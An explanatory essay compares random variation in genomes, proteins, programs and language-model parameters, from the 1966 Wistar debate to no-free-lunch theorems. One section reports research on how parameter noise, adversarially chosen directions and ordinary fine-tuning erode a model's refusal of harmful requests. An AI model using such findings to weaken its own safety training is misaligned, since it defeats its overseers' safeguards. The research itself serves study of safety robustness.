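# Why random changes to genomes and neural networks so often give working results

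## What does it mean for random variation to give non-arbitrary results?

Random variation is change that happens without regard to whether it will help. A cell makes occasional errors when it copies its DNA, and the copying process doesn't favour errors that would help the organism. Engineers can similarly add random numbers to the internal settings of a trained artificial neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots. Many of the altered genomes and networks still work much as before, though one might expect random changes to break them. The effects of the changes also follow patterns, and a few of the changes are improvements.

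Some basic biology explains why people found this puzzling. DNA is a long string written in four chemical letters. To make a protein, a cell reads the string three letters at a time, and each triplet either specifies one of 20 amino acids or marks the end of the protein. The resulting chain folds up and does some job, such as speeding up a chemical reaction. A mutation is any change to the string, such as one letter swapped for another or a stretch lost or doubled. Fitness is an organism's expected success at leaving offspring, and natural selection is the process by which heritable variants with higher fitness become more common. Selection can only act on variants that mutation has already supplied, so if nearly all mutations produced rubbish, there would be little of use to select.

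### The challenge at the Wistar Institute

Mathematicians, physicists and biologists met at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia in April 1966 to discuss that worry. The meeting grew out of two picnics in Geneva the summer before, where four mathematically minded guests raised doubts about Darwinism with the only two biologists present. *Mathematical Challenges to the Neo-Darwinian Interpretation of Evolution* (Moorhead and Kaplan, 1967) contains the talks and the sometimes impolite discussion.

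Murray Eden, a professor of electrical engineering at MIT, calculated that there are 20<sup>250</sup>, or about 10<sup>325</sup>, possible proteins 250 amino acids long. He then estimated how many protein molecules life on Earth could ever have made, using deliberately high assumptions: a layer of cells a centimetre thick over the whole planet for 10 billion years, with each molecule lasting one second. He got about 10<sup>52</sup>. So life has tried almost none of the possible proteins, yet those it has tried include every useful protein there has ever been.

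Eden could think of two explanations: either useful proteins are so common that almost any chain of amino acids is useful, or the space of possible chains has regularities that lead from one useful protein to another. He doubted the first because known proteins have rather similar proportions of each amino acid. This is weak evidence, since proteins with shared ancestors would resemble one another anyway. That left the second explanation. "It is the character of the constraint that makes things possible, not the variation," he said in the discussion, and he thought biologists had yet to describe the regularities involved.

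He drew a comparison with language, saying that no formal language tolerates random changes to its sentences, because such changes almost always destroy the meaning. He added that attempts to make computers learn by random variation and selection had been "spectacularly unsuccessful", even though a computer can try billions of variants.

Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, of the University of Paris, made the objection more precise. Two genomes are close if they differ by a few letters, while two organisms are close if they are built alike and respond to the world alike. He asked why these two kinds of closeness should be related, since in computer programs they are not. If a program is changed at random, by letters or by blocks, "it just jams". He put the chance of getting any output at all below 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup>, but he did not derive this figure in his talk.

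Richard Lewontin, a population geneticist, replied that the effects of many single amino-acid changes were already known. Some destroy an enzyme, others shift the acidity at which it works best, and a very large proportion do not make the molecule useless. C. H. Waddington, the biologist who was chairing, said that an altered gene still produces some protein, whereas an altered program may produce nothing.

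Schützenberger accepted the facts but wanted an explanation for them: "I am asking for you to tell me what principle to use." Richard Levins suggested that evolution had itself shaped the relation between genomes and organisms. Schützenberger answered that this made the problem harder, because random changes would then have had to produce that relation too.

The argument from computer programs fails as a prediction about organisms. *The Legacy of the Wistar Conference* (2022), a chapter in a book on mathematical anti-evolutionism, rejects the challenges and traces their influence on later writers who deny evolution. But Schützenberger's request for a principle was fair, and nobody at the conference really answered it.

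### Maynard Smith's word game

John Maynard Smith, a British evolutionary biologist, had in fact published the outline of an answer before the symposium met. Maynard Smith (1962), in *The Limitations of Molecular Evolution*, compared the evolution of proteins to a game in which the player turns one word into another by changing a letter at a time, and every word on the way must be a real one. (Lewis Carroll had published the puzzle in 1879, as *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution* recounts.) The version that people remember is the later one. Maynard Smith (1970), in *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space*, was replying to a critic named Salisbury, whose argument from the number of possible sequences was much like Eden's. His example was:

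WORD → WORE → GORE → GONE → GENE

The words stand for proteins and the letters for amino acids. Nonsense words are banned because every intermediate protein must work. Selection would usually remove a broken one before a second mutation could repair it.

Evolution can move from one working protein to another by single mutations if enough of the proteins one mutation away also work. Suppose one mutation can turn a working protein X into any of N other proteins, and a fraction f of those are at least as good as X in some environment. If fN is greater than 1, working proteins have more than one working neighbour on average, and they form a network that evolution can move through. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 possible single substitutions, and the genetic code allows roughly 1,000 of them in one mutational step, so f has to exceed about 1 in 1,000.

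The condition does not depend on the total number of possible proteins. Eden's 10<sup>325</sup> could be 10<sup>3,000</sup> and the condition would be no harder to meet, because only the neighbourhood of proteins that already work matters. *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life on Earth?* goes further and dismisses numbers such as 20<sup>100</sup> as "straw men", on the grounds that there are many possible routes to a protein with a desirable function. Maynard Smith did not need so strong a claim, and he thought that the useful fraction of all sequences was probably far below 1 in 1,000.

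Maynard Smith's argument did need working proteins to be clustered, meaning that a sequence next to a working protein must be much likelier to work than one picked at random from the whole space. English words are clustered in this way. Smerlak (2021), in *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk*, took about 2,400 four-letter English words and found that 2,268 of them belong to a single connected group. There are 456,976 possible four-letter strings, each with 100 neighbours that differ by one letter. If the words were spread evenly among those strings, each would have about half a neighbour on average, too few to connect them. They connect because English spelling has structure. Seven-letter words are less connected, and the largest group contained only 2,081 of 10,926. Maynard Smith expected proteins to resemble the four-letter words, with some useful proteins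 isolated where evolution cannot reach them.

A population may not take a connected path even when one exists. Schützenberger made this point at the Wistar meeting, where he said the problem is whether there is a reasonable chance of finding a path. Smerlak simulated populations of 1,000 words with a high mutation rate. Populations that started from WORD almost always reached GENE within 10,000 generations, but those that started from OPUS seldom reached ARTS, although a four-step path exists (through ONUS, ANUS and ANTS). The words along that path are fragile, meaning that few of their mutants are real words, and they lie away from the centre of the network. Populations that didn't reach ARTS in the first few generations got trapped among the better-connected words at the centre.

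Experiments are needed to establish whether real proteins satisfy the condition, but computation can give a hint. In *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap*, Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2024) played the game with real proteins, using a language model trained on protein sequences to predict whether each intermediate would be functional. For two related bacterial enzymes that differ at 163 positions, they found paths whose intermediates all scored between the two endpoints. For two proteins that fold into quite different shapes, the path included a series of intermediates with poor scores. These are a model's predictions, and Kantroo and colleagues think even the good paths probably contain some proteins that would not work.

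### Neural networks in the same terms

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters, of which large language models have billions. Training means finding parameter values that make the network do a desired task, and the loss is a number that measures how badly it currently does that task. The standard method, gradient descent, calculates for every parameter at once which direction of small change would lower the loss, moves all the parameters slightly that way, and repeats. Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later phase that adapts the model to narrower tasks or to a preferred way of responding.

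Adding noise to a neural network's parameters is random variation in the sense used here, whereas gradient descent is not, because each of its steps uses information about which changes would help. If an experimenter then scores the noisy copies and keeps the better ones, the noise corresponds to mutation and the scoring to selection.

The parallel is loose in places, since noise can be arbitrarily small but even the smallest mutation replaces a whole letter. But on the point that divided the Wistar meeting, networks resemble organisms more than Schützenberger's programs. A stray character will often stop a program from running, whereas a network with slightly altered parameters still runs and gives an output, good or bad, much as Waddington's altered gene still gives a protein.

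A configuration is one complete genome, program text, or setting of all of a network's parameters. The search space is the set of all configurations, together with the small changes that lead from one to another. An outcome is what a configuration produces, such as a molecule's shape, an organism's trait, or the function a network computes. Biologists call the rule that maps genetic sequences to traits the genotype–phenotype map. The corresponding rule for networks is the parameter–function map.

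### Two meanings of "random"

Some of the disagreement in 1966 was about the meaning of "random". Eden called variation random if every elementary change is equally probable. He also quoted the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, who called mutation random because nobody can predict where the next one will fall and there is no known correlation between particular environmental conditions and a given mutation. Mayr accepted that some places in the genome could mutate far more often than others. Eden thought this use of the word was too loose. Maynard Smith in effect agreed with Mayr, assuming that mutations are not random chemically but are random with respect to their chances of improving a protein.

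So "random" can mean blind to benefit, which is the sense that evolutionary theory needs. It can also suggest that all outcomes are equally likely, and this is the sense that makes orderly results look miraculous. Blindness does not imply it. Nor does Eden's assumption, because equally likely changes can give very unequal outcomes. Let M be the map from configurations to outcomes, so that M(x) is the outcome of configuration x. Then the probability of an outcome y is

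P(y) = Σ P(x), summed over every x for which M(x) = y,

P(y) = n(y) / K, if all K configurations are equally likely and n(y) of them produce y.

The genetic code is a small example. Six of the 64 DNA triplets specify the amino acid leucine and only one specifies tryptophan. If every triplet is equally likely to be drawn, leucine will come up six times as often as tryptophan because more triplets map to it. With continuous parameters, an integral replaces the sum, and volume replaces counting. The formula alone doesn't show whether the more common outcomes also tend to be simpler.

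A mutation starts from a parent and moves a short way rather than drawing from the whole space, so P(x) is large only for configurations near that parent, and the result depends on where the parent is in the space. For example, the triplet CTG specifies leucine, and four of its nine possible single-letter changes still give leucine. The triplet TGG specifies tryptophan, but none of its nine changes gives tryptophan, and two give a stop signal, which cuts the protein short. Robustness, the share of small random changes that leave the outcome the same, is therefore four-ninths for CTG and zero for TGG, even though the mutation process is the same for both and happens regardless of its effect on the protein.

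### Harmless, patterned, useful

Evolvability, in the broad sense, is the capacity to produce heritable variation, some of which is useful. Authors disagree about how much of this the definition should require. *The causes of evolvability and their evolution*, a review of experimental work, requires the variation to be both heritable and adaptive. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who study genotype–phenotype maps instead count how many different phenotypes mutation can reach, either from one genotype or from all the genotypes that share a phenotype. This count ignores whether any of the phenotypes is an improvement, so a genotype whose mutations led to many different lethal phenotypes would score well.

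This is one instance of a wider confusion among three claims: that random changes are often harmless, that their effects are patterned, and that some of them are useful. Each can be true without the others. Changing CTG to CTA leaves the protein unchanged, so it is harmless but not useful. Some single-letter changes to TGG always produce a stop signal, so their effect is patterned, but it is usually damaging.

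Random variation can be useful even if most changes are harmful. Maynard Smith's condition would hold even if 998 of a protein's 1,000 neighbours were ruined, as long as the other two worked. Schützenberger could have been right that most changes are destructive and still have been wrong about evolution. Likewise, showing that a network tolerates nearly all the noise added to it does not show that any of that noise improves it.

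The claims also need different evidence. Comparing performance before and after a change is enough to show that it is harmless. A pattern shows up only across many changes, when some outcomes recur more often than others. Whether a change is useful depends on the surroundings. Lewontin told Schützenberger that an organism already suited to its surroundings has little room for improvement there, but that when the surroundings change, some former errors may no longer be errors. For a neural network, the surroundings are the task, and noise that raises its score on one task can lower its score on another.

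## How often does a small random change do harm?

How often a small random change does harm depends heavily on what is changing. About 1 new mutation in 100 kills the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, compared with about 40 in 100 for some viruses. Mutations that don't kill also vary widely in how much harm they do, and may slow growth by a third or by only a thousandth. Biologists therefore try to measure the distribution of fitness effects, which is the share of new mutations that cause each size of harm or benefit.

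Natural selection makes this distribution hard to measure. Organisms with harmful mutations die or are outcompeted before anyone can count them, so these mutations are underrepresented among the survivors. Experimenters have to either stop selection from acting or build the mutants deliberately.

### Bacteria and viruses

Robert, Ollion and colleagues (2018), in *Mutation dynamics and fitness effects followed in single cells*, stopped selection almost completely. They grew *E. coli* in a chip with more than 1,000 channels, each closed at one end and wide enough for a single row of cells. When the cell at the closed end divides, one daughter stays there and the growing row pushes the other cells towards the opening, so the end cell keeps its place whether it grows well or badly. A microscope photographed the channels every four minutes for three days, or about 200 generations, and software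 calculated each end cell's growth rate.

Normal *E. coli* gets only about one mutation per ten cell lines over 60 hours, too few for this to be informative. So the team disabled a gene that helps repair copying errors, which raised the number to about 20 per line and about 20,000 in total. They estimated the mutation rate in a separate experiment, in which a fluorescent repair protein formed a bright spot wherever a copying error occurred. Because the experiments were separate, they couldn't match individual mutations to individual slowdowns. But they could calculate the average effect of a mutation, and the shape of the distribution of effects, from how growth rates spread out as mutations accumulated.

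About 1% of the mutations were lethal, and another 0.3% cut the growth rate by more than 30%. The non-lethal mutations reduced the growth rate by 0.31% on average, and a few very harmful ones account for much of that average. Robert and colleagues give an example of a distribution with roughly the right average and spread, in which about 96% of non-lethal mutations would reduce the growth rate by less than 0.1%. Other distributions could fit too, although this one also gives about the right number of mutations that reduce the growth rate by more than 30%.

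These harmful effects are smaller than earlier estimates, which came from experiments with fewer than 100 lines and some remaining selection. The result doesn't seem to depend on the kind of mutation, since a strain whose mutations were nearly all of one chemical type gave much the same distribution.

The measured rate of harm may well depend on the conditions, because the cells lived in a steady and comfortable environment. A mutation that ruined a gene needed only during starvation would have looked harmless. *E. coli* can do without more than 90% of its genes if it loses them one at a time, according to earlier work cited in *The Fitness Effects of Random Mutations in Single-Stranded DNA and RNA Bacteriophages* (Domingo-Calap, Cuevas and Sanjuán, 2009). So a mutation could damage any one of many genes without much immediate effect.

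Random mutations do far more harm to viruses. Domingo-Calap and colleagues built mutants of two viruses that infect *E. coli*, changing one randomly chosen letter in each. If a mutant produced no virus, they repeated the procedure without the mutation to check that the procedure itself was not at fault. In ΦX174, which has a DNA genome, 9 of 45 mutations were lethal. In Qβ, whose genome is made of the related molecule RNA, 12 of 42 were lethal. The nonlethal mutations reduced fitness by an average of 13% in ΦX174 and 10% in Qβ, more than 30 times the figure for *E. coli*. Earlier experiments of the same kind had found that about 40% of mutations were lethal in vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects animals, and in tobacco etch virus.

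The likely reason is that these genomes are very compact. Those of ΦX174 and Qβ are only about 5,000 letters long, and nearly all of those letters code for protein. Some of the proteins do several jobs, and there is little backup if one fails. Two of the twelve lethal mutations in Qβ did not change a protein. One swapped a triplet for another that codes for the same amino acid, and the other fell between genes. So a change that alters no protein, like the change from CTG to CTA, is usually harmless, but not always.

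The same team also used the older method of letting mutations accumulate in viruses under weak selection. On average, each mutation reduced fitness about half as much as the engineered mutations did, even with lethal mutations excluded. Selection within each small colony of viruses probably removed some of the more harmful mutations, and interactions among the accumulated mutations may also have contributed to the difference.

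Researchers have to count lethal mutations carefully, because a virus can also fail to grow when an experiment goes wrong. For *The Mutational Robustness of Influenza A Virus* (2016), Visher, Whitefield and colleagues made 128 influenza viruses with one mutation each, and called a mutation lethal only after three separate attempts to grow the virus had failed.

How much harm a mutation does also depends on how well adapted the parent was. *Strain-dependent mutational effects for Pepino mosaic virus in a natural host* describes 25 mutations that each changed an amino acid in a mild strain of a plant virus. Four were lethal, but the other 21 mutants were on average about 3% fitter than their parent, which suggests that the parent had much room to improve. A well-adapted parent has less room to improve. Robert and colleagues saw no mutation that sped up growth by more than 20%, and had expected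 none because their strain already grew nearly as fast as it could. In the computer simulations of *Phenotypic effect of mutations in evolving populations of RNA molecules*, only 0.59% of mutations were beneficial in populations that had stopped improving, while 46% were harmful and 53% were neutral.

### Working proteins and random ones

Biologists can test a single protein much more thoroughly than a whole genome. In deep mutational scanning, they make nearly every possible single amino-acid change and test all the variants together. They then use DNA sequencing to see which variants have become rarer.

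*Site-saturation mutagenesis of 500 human protein domains* (Beltran, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of mutations in human protein domains on an unusually large scale. A domain is a part of a protein that folds by itself, typically about 100 amino acids long. The team attached each variant of a domain to a fragment of an enzyme that yeast needs to grow. If the variant misfolds, the cell destroys it along with the fragment, and the yeast grows slowly. The team obtained usable measurements for 563,534 variants in 522 domains.

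Changes in the buried core of a domain did more damage than changes on its surface. Swapping in proline, an amino acid that makes the protein chain rigid, did the most damage overall.

But the test measures how much of the protein is present in the cell, which is only loosely related to whether the organism is harmed. Of the 621 variants that doctors had already classed as causing or probably causing disease, 61% made the domain detectably less stable, as did 40% of the 322 classed as benign or probably benign. Evidently people can often stay healthy when a protein loses some stability. The other 39% of the disease variants do their damage in some other way, for example by disrupting the surface of a protein that binds DNA. The domains in the results are also a selected group, since many of the 1,248 the team started with gave too weak a signal to use.

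Mutations can look much more harmful when the test measures how well a protein does its job. *Local fitness landscape of the green fluorescent protein* (Sarkisyan et al., 2016) measured the brightness of tens of thousands of variants of a glowing jellyfish protein. About three-quarters of the variants with a single mutation glowed less brightly than the original. This is consistent with the *E. coli* result, because mutations in *E. coli* can fall in genes that hardly matter at the time, or leave the protein unchanged, and a slightly worse protein may not affect the cell's growth. In the jellyfish study, every mutation altered the protein being tested, and even a small loss of brightness counted as harm.

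Even so, a mutant of a working protein is far more likely to work than a protein with a random sequence. In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, Keefe and Szostak (2001) made about 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> proteins, each containing 80 random amino acids, and searched for ones that bind ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. They found four kinds, unrelated to one another or to any known protein, and estimated that about 1 in 10<sup>11</sup> random sequences can bind ATP.

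This goes some way to settling what Eden was unsure about at the Wistar meeting. It is not true that almost any chain of amino acids will do a given job. On the other hand, there are about 10<sup>104</sup> possible chains of 80 amino acids, so a rate of 1 in 10<sup>11</sup> would still leave about 10<sup>93</sup> that bind ATP. (Binding ATP is also a fairly simple job, and a harder one would presumably have fewer solutions.)

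Suppose that only one in ten single mutants of an ATP-binding protein could still bind ATP. Such a mutant would be 10 billion times as likely to bind ATP as a random sequence. Maynard Smith's argument depends on this clustering, which explains how working sequences can be rare overall but common among the single mutants of a working protein.

### Programs

Schützenberger's claim that a randomly altered program "just jams" can also be tested. Schulte and colleagues (2014), in *Software mutational robustness*, made random edits to 22 programs, 14 of which were production software. Each edit deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code, and the team then ran the program's test suite, the checks its developers use to confirm that it works. More than 30% of the edits left every test passing. This was true in several programming languages and for edits to the low-level instructions that a processor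 runs.

Some of the 30% of changes that passed the tests must have broken something untested, because no test suite checks everything. But if this were the main explanation, more thorough testing should reduce the share that pass by a lot. Schulte and colleagues found only a limited relation between that share and how thorough the tests were.

The type of edit also matters. Swapping whole statements usually leaves a program's grammar intact, while changing single characters often stops it from running. Schützenberger was probably close to right about single characters in source code. But he made the same claim about blocks of code, where his estimate of less than 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup> was wrong by about a thousand orders of magnitude.

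### Language models

The equivalent experiment for a language model is to add noise to its parameters and test it again. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) drew a random number for every parameter from a bell curve, multiplied them all by a noise scale, and added the results to the parameters. The random numbers determine the direction of the move through parameter space, and the noise scale determines its length. They then tested the model's general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety, which here means not complying with harmful requests.

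Small amounts of noise left some scores unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, scored 0.84 in mathematics and 0.76 in general knowledge, and kept exactly those scores up to a noise scale of 0.0015. Chen and colleagues call such a region a basin, and they found that bigger models have wider basins. The Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters barely has one, and the 32-billion version's basin is nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion version's.

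The noise is tiny for each parameter, but there are a great many parameters. The total length of the move is about

length ≈ σ√n,

where σ is the noise scale and n is the number of parameters. For a scale of 0.003 and 7 billion parameters, this gives a length of about 250. That figure is useful for comparing random noise with other ways of changing a model.

Nobody can test every direction, but a random sample gives a statistical bound on the share that leave the score unchanged. If 50 random directions all left it unchanged, for example, we could be 99% confident that at least about 90% of all directions would. Chen and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to conclude with 99% confidence that over 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged at a noise scale of 0.01, and over 65% at 0.02.

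The noise scales are less trustworthy than the general finding. Chen and colleagues elsewhere give the width of the same safety basin as 0.003. Their raw figures also show the model's coding score falling to zero by a noise scale of 0.006, so it would be odd if noise of 0.01 usually had no effect on safety. The raw scores show the basin whichever scale is right.

A model's score can stay the same even when the model changes, because each test answer counts only as right or wrong. When the team instead scored the probability that the model gave to the correct text, the flat floor disappeared and the score varied smoothly with the noise. So the noise alters the model straight away, but at first too little to change which answers are right. Chen and colleagues argue that this isn't the full explanation, because a noisy model inside the basin often words its solution quite differently and still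 reaches the correct answer. That is a fair point, but a basin still depends partly on the test, much as a program's robustness depends partly on its test suite.

### Random directions and chosen ones

Most directions are harmless because the model's behaviour depends strongly on only a few of them, but changes along those few can be very harmful. Chen and colleagues used optimisation to search for the most damaging direction, keeping the change the same length as the random noise. Along that direction, all of the model's abilities collapsed at the smallest step they tried. They found the same sudden collapse in every model they examined.

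You can therefore infer little from a wide basin about the effect of a change that is chosen rather than random. Chen and colleagues prove that a basin limits the damage from any change, provided that the model runs with noise added. But for Qwen2.5-7B the guarantee covers only changes up to a length of about 0.01, roughly 25,000 times shorter than the random changes the model tolerates.

The harm from fine-tuning lies somewhere between the random case and the worst case, and researchers disagree about where. Chen and colleagues suggest that benign fine-tuning should do less harm than random noise of the same size, because it is meant to improve the model. Their results support this only in part. Moving towards an official fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B preserved safety about as well as moving at random. But safety scores fell sooner when moving towards a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, a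 set of instructions and answers that differs more from the model's original training data. Qi and colleagues had already found that a single pass through Alpaca raised the rate of harmful responses in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8% (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, 2023).

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that it is a mistake to think of fine-tuning as a random move at all. They start by working out what would happen if it were. For a short random move of length η, the expected damage to some ability, such as refusing harmful requests, is about

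expected damage ≈ (η² / 2n) × Tr(F).

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to movement in each direction. Tr(F) is the sum of these sensitivities over all n directions, so Tr(F)/n is their average. If the ability depends on only 1,000 directions out of 7 billion, a random move puts about one part in 7 million of its squared length into those directions. By this calculation, fine-tuning a model on something unrelated to safety should hardly ever make it unsafe.

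In practice, fine-tuning often does harm. One reason is that the update depends on the task, so it may point towards the sensitive directions from the start. Springer and colleagues focus more on the case where it doesn't. Gradient descent recalculates its direction at every step, so the path can curve. If it curves towards the sensitive directions, the distance moved along them grows with the square of the training time t. The damage grows with the square of that distance, and therefore as t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

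The t⁴ law applies only early in training, and only if the path curves the wrong way. For simplicity, the mathematics also assumes that the model starts out perfectly trained in the ability concerned, though Springer and colleagues say that weaker assumptions would be enough.

Their experiments test a simpler claim, that harm depends on the direction of an update. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and measured how far each update overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they fine-tuned all the parameters, the overlap distinguished the datasets that harmed safety from those that did little damage, with one exception. The overlap was not clearly related to harm when they used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that restricts the form of the update. They did not measure the curving itself, because the calculation needed too much compute. So there is reasonable evidence that direction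 matters, and much less for the t⁴ law.

The table puts the main measurements together. They use different yardsticks, so it would be a mistake to rank the systems by their percentages.

| Random change | Test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20,000 copying errors in *E. coli* | Growth and survival of single cells | 1% lethal; the rest cost 0.31% of growth rate on average | Robert and colleagues |
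| 45 single-letter changes in the virus ΦX174 | Growth | 20% lethal; the rest cost 13% on average | Domingo-Calap and colleagues |
| 42 single-letter changes in the virus Qβ | Growth | 29% lethal; the rest cost 10% on average | Domingo-Calap and colleagues |
| 563,534 variants of protein domains | Amount of protein in yeast | 61% of disease variants and 40% of benign variants less stable | Beltran and colleagues |
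| Single mutations in green fluorescent protein | Brightness | About 75% dimmer | Sarkisyan and colleagues |
| Random edits to 22 programs | Test suite | Over 30% passed every test | Schulte and colleagues |
| Random noise in Qwen2.5-7B | Safety score | Over 90% of directions harmless, at a stated noise scale of 0.01 | Chen and colleagues |

### When changes accumulate

A system that tolerates one random change may not tolerate ten. As mutations accumulate in green fluorescent protein, its fluorescence falls much faster than expected from the effects of single mutations. Most single mutants still glow, if less brightly, but Sarkisyan and colleagues found that half of the variants with four mutations did not glow at all. This is an example of epistasis, where the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present.

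Their explanation is that each mutation makes the protein a little less stable, and nothing much happens until the stability runs out. The standard physics of folding shows why. A protein constantly folds and unfolds, and the fraction that is folded at any moment is

fraction folded = 1 / (1 + e<sup>ΔG/RT</sup>),

where ΔG is the energy of the folded state relative to the unfolded one, and RT is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole at ordinary temperatures. The more negative ΔG is, the more stable the protein.

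Take an invented protein with a ΔG of −5, and suppose that every mutation adds 1:

| Mutations | ΔG (kcal/mol) | Fraction folded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 99.98% |
| 1 | −4 | 99.9% |
| 2 | −3 | 99.3% |
| 3 | −2 | 97% |
| 4 | −1 | 84% |
| 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | +1 | 16% |

The first and fifth mutations change the protein's energy by the same amount, but the first has almost no effect on the amount of working protein, while the fifth removes about a third of it. Srivastava and colleagues use the term global epistasis for cases like this, in which a mutation's effect depends on a single overall property, such as stability, and not on which mutations came before.

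This also resolves an apparent conflict with the survey of human domains, in which Beltran and colleagues found that epistasis makes only a small contribution to stability. They fitted a model in which a given mutation changes the folding energy by the same amount in every member of a family of related domains, and it accounted for about 80% of the variation that any model could have explained. But their finding is about energy. Mutations whose effects on energy simply add up can still interact strongly in their effect on whether the protein works, because folding depends on energy in a highly nonlinear way.

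A language model's basin also has an edge. In Chen and colleagues' raw figures, Qwen2.5-7B's coding score starts at 0.88 and falls to 0.80 at a noise scale of 0.003, 0.74 at 0.004, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. More than nine-tenths of the loss comes in the second half of that range. The resemblance to the protein is striking, but nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

Tolerance doesn't always end this way. In the *E. coli* lines in the chip, a new mutation was no more likely to be lethal after many mutations than the first had been. This may be because the mutations were so spread out. *E. coli* has roughly 4,000 genes, and if each were equally likely to be hit, the chance that at least two of 20 mutations fell in the same gene would be only about 1 in 20. In viruses with RNA genomes, according to Domingo-Calap and colleagues, later mutations even tend to do less harm than earlier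 ones.

Where there is an edge beyond which further changes do harm, it is hard to detect in advance. The invented protein with three mutations works almost as well as the original, so a test of how well it works would hardly reveal that it has lost most of its safety margin. A network's margin can depend on how it is trained. Chen and colleagues pre-trained a small language model while continually adding noise to its parameters, and it ended up with a wider basin than a model trained in the usual way. It was slightly worse at predicting text at first, with a loss of 2.97 against 2.94. After both models were fine-tuned on Alpaca, its performance on the original kind of text had declined less, with a loss of 3.37 against 3.49.

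## Do the no-free-lunch theorems rule this out?

If mutants of a working protein are far more likely to work than random sequences, searching near what already works should beat guessing. But the no-free-lunch theorems, from the 1990s, seem to show that no search method is better than any other. Opponents of evolution have used them to argue that mutation and selection could not have produced complex organisms.

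### What the theorems prove

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered searches that try one point at a time and learn only the score of each point they try. The number of points is finite, and so is the number of possible scores. A problem, f, gives every point a score. A search method is a rule for choosing the next point from the points and scores seen so far, and only tries of new points count. Wolpert and Macready proved that for any two methods a and b, and any number of tries m,

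Σ P(s | f, m, a) = Σ P(s | f, m, b), summed over every possible problem f,

where s is any sequence of m scores. So if all problems are equally likely, all methods have the same chance of producing any given sequence of scores. Climbing uphill is then no better a way to find high points than going downhill. A method that beats random guessing on some problems must do worse than guessing on the others, by the same total amount.

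*Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (Häggström, 2005) explains the proof in terms of probability. Picking a problem at random from all possible problems is the same as picking a random score for each point separately. The scores seen so far then contain no information about the rest, so it makes no difference which point the method tries next. Häggström compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck spread face down, where no order of turning over the cards is better than another.

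The version for learning came slightly earlier. A learning algorithm sees some examples with the right answers and has to predict the answers for others. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, counted only errors on examples outside the training data, and showed that for any two algorithms there are, loosely speaking, as many problems on which the first does better as problems on which the second does. Researchers often choose between algorithms by cross-validation, which means testing them on data held back from training and taking the best, but over all possible problems, taking the worst would do equally well.

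*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example in which someone predicts each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on previous days. Over three days, there are eight possible histories. Every prediction rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. This is true both of a rule that expects tomorrow to be like today and of one that expects the opposite.

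### Three points in a line

A small search problem shows how the no-free-lunch result depends on averaging over all possible problems. Suppose three points in a line each have the value 0 or 1, and the goal is to find a 1 in two tries. There are eight possible problems: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. Trying any two points fails only if both are 0, which happens in two of the eight problems, so every method succeeds on the other six.

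In six of the problems, all except 010 and 101, the value changes at most once along the line. Among these six, trying both ends fails only on 000, while trying the left end and then the middle fails on 000 and 001.

| Problems | Both ends succeeds on | Left end, then middle succeeds on |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 | 6 | 6 |
| The 6 that change value at most once | 5 | 4 |
| The other 2 (010 and 101) | 1 | 2 |

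In the six smooth problems, a point next to a 0 is likely to be another 0, so it is better to look further away. But evolution usually starts from something that works. Suppose we know the left end is a 1 and want to find a second 1. Of the three smooth problems that start with a 1, the middle is a 1 in two and the far end in only one, so it is better to search nearby. Across all the problems that start with a 1, smooth or not, the middle and the far end are equally likely to be a 1.

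If the problems in a set are equally likely, all methods do equally well on it if and only if shuffling any problem's scores among the points always gives a problem in the set. Igel and Toussaint describe the proof, by Schumacher, Vose and Whitley, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. The full set of eight problems meets this condition. The six smooth problems don't, because swapping the last two values of 001 gives 010, which is not one of the six. Igel and Toussaint extended the result to problems that are not equally likely. All methods then do equally well if and only if any two problems that are shuffled versions of each other have the same probability.

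Realistic problems are unlikely to meet this condition. Igel and Toussaint point out that even a weak limit on steepness breaks it. Suppose that neighbouring points in every problem in the set differ in score by less than the largest gap between the highest and lowest scores of any one problem. Shuffling the problem with that largest gap could put its highest and lowest scores side by side. This would exceed the limit, so the shuffled problem can't be in the set.

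When the condition fails, some method does better than another, but we still don't know which one. Wolpert and Macready stress that structure alone does not justify a particular method, because the method has to suit the structure. The problems 010 and 101 are a structured set too, and on them it is better to try an end and then the middle. Mutation and selection therefore need a particular kind of structure, in which good points tend to have good neighbours. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) gives a condition on the fitness of neighbouring points under which local search beats blind search.

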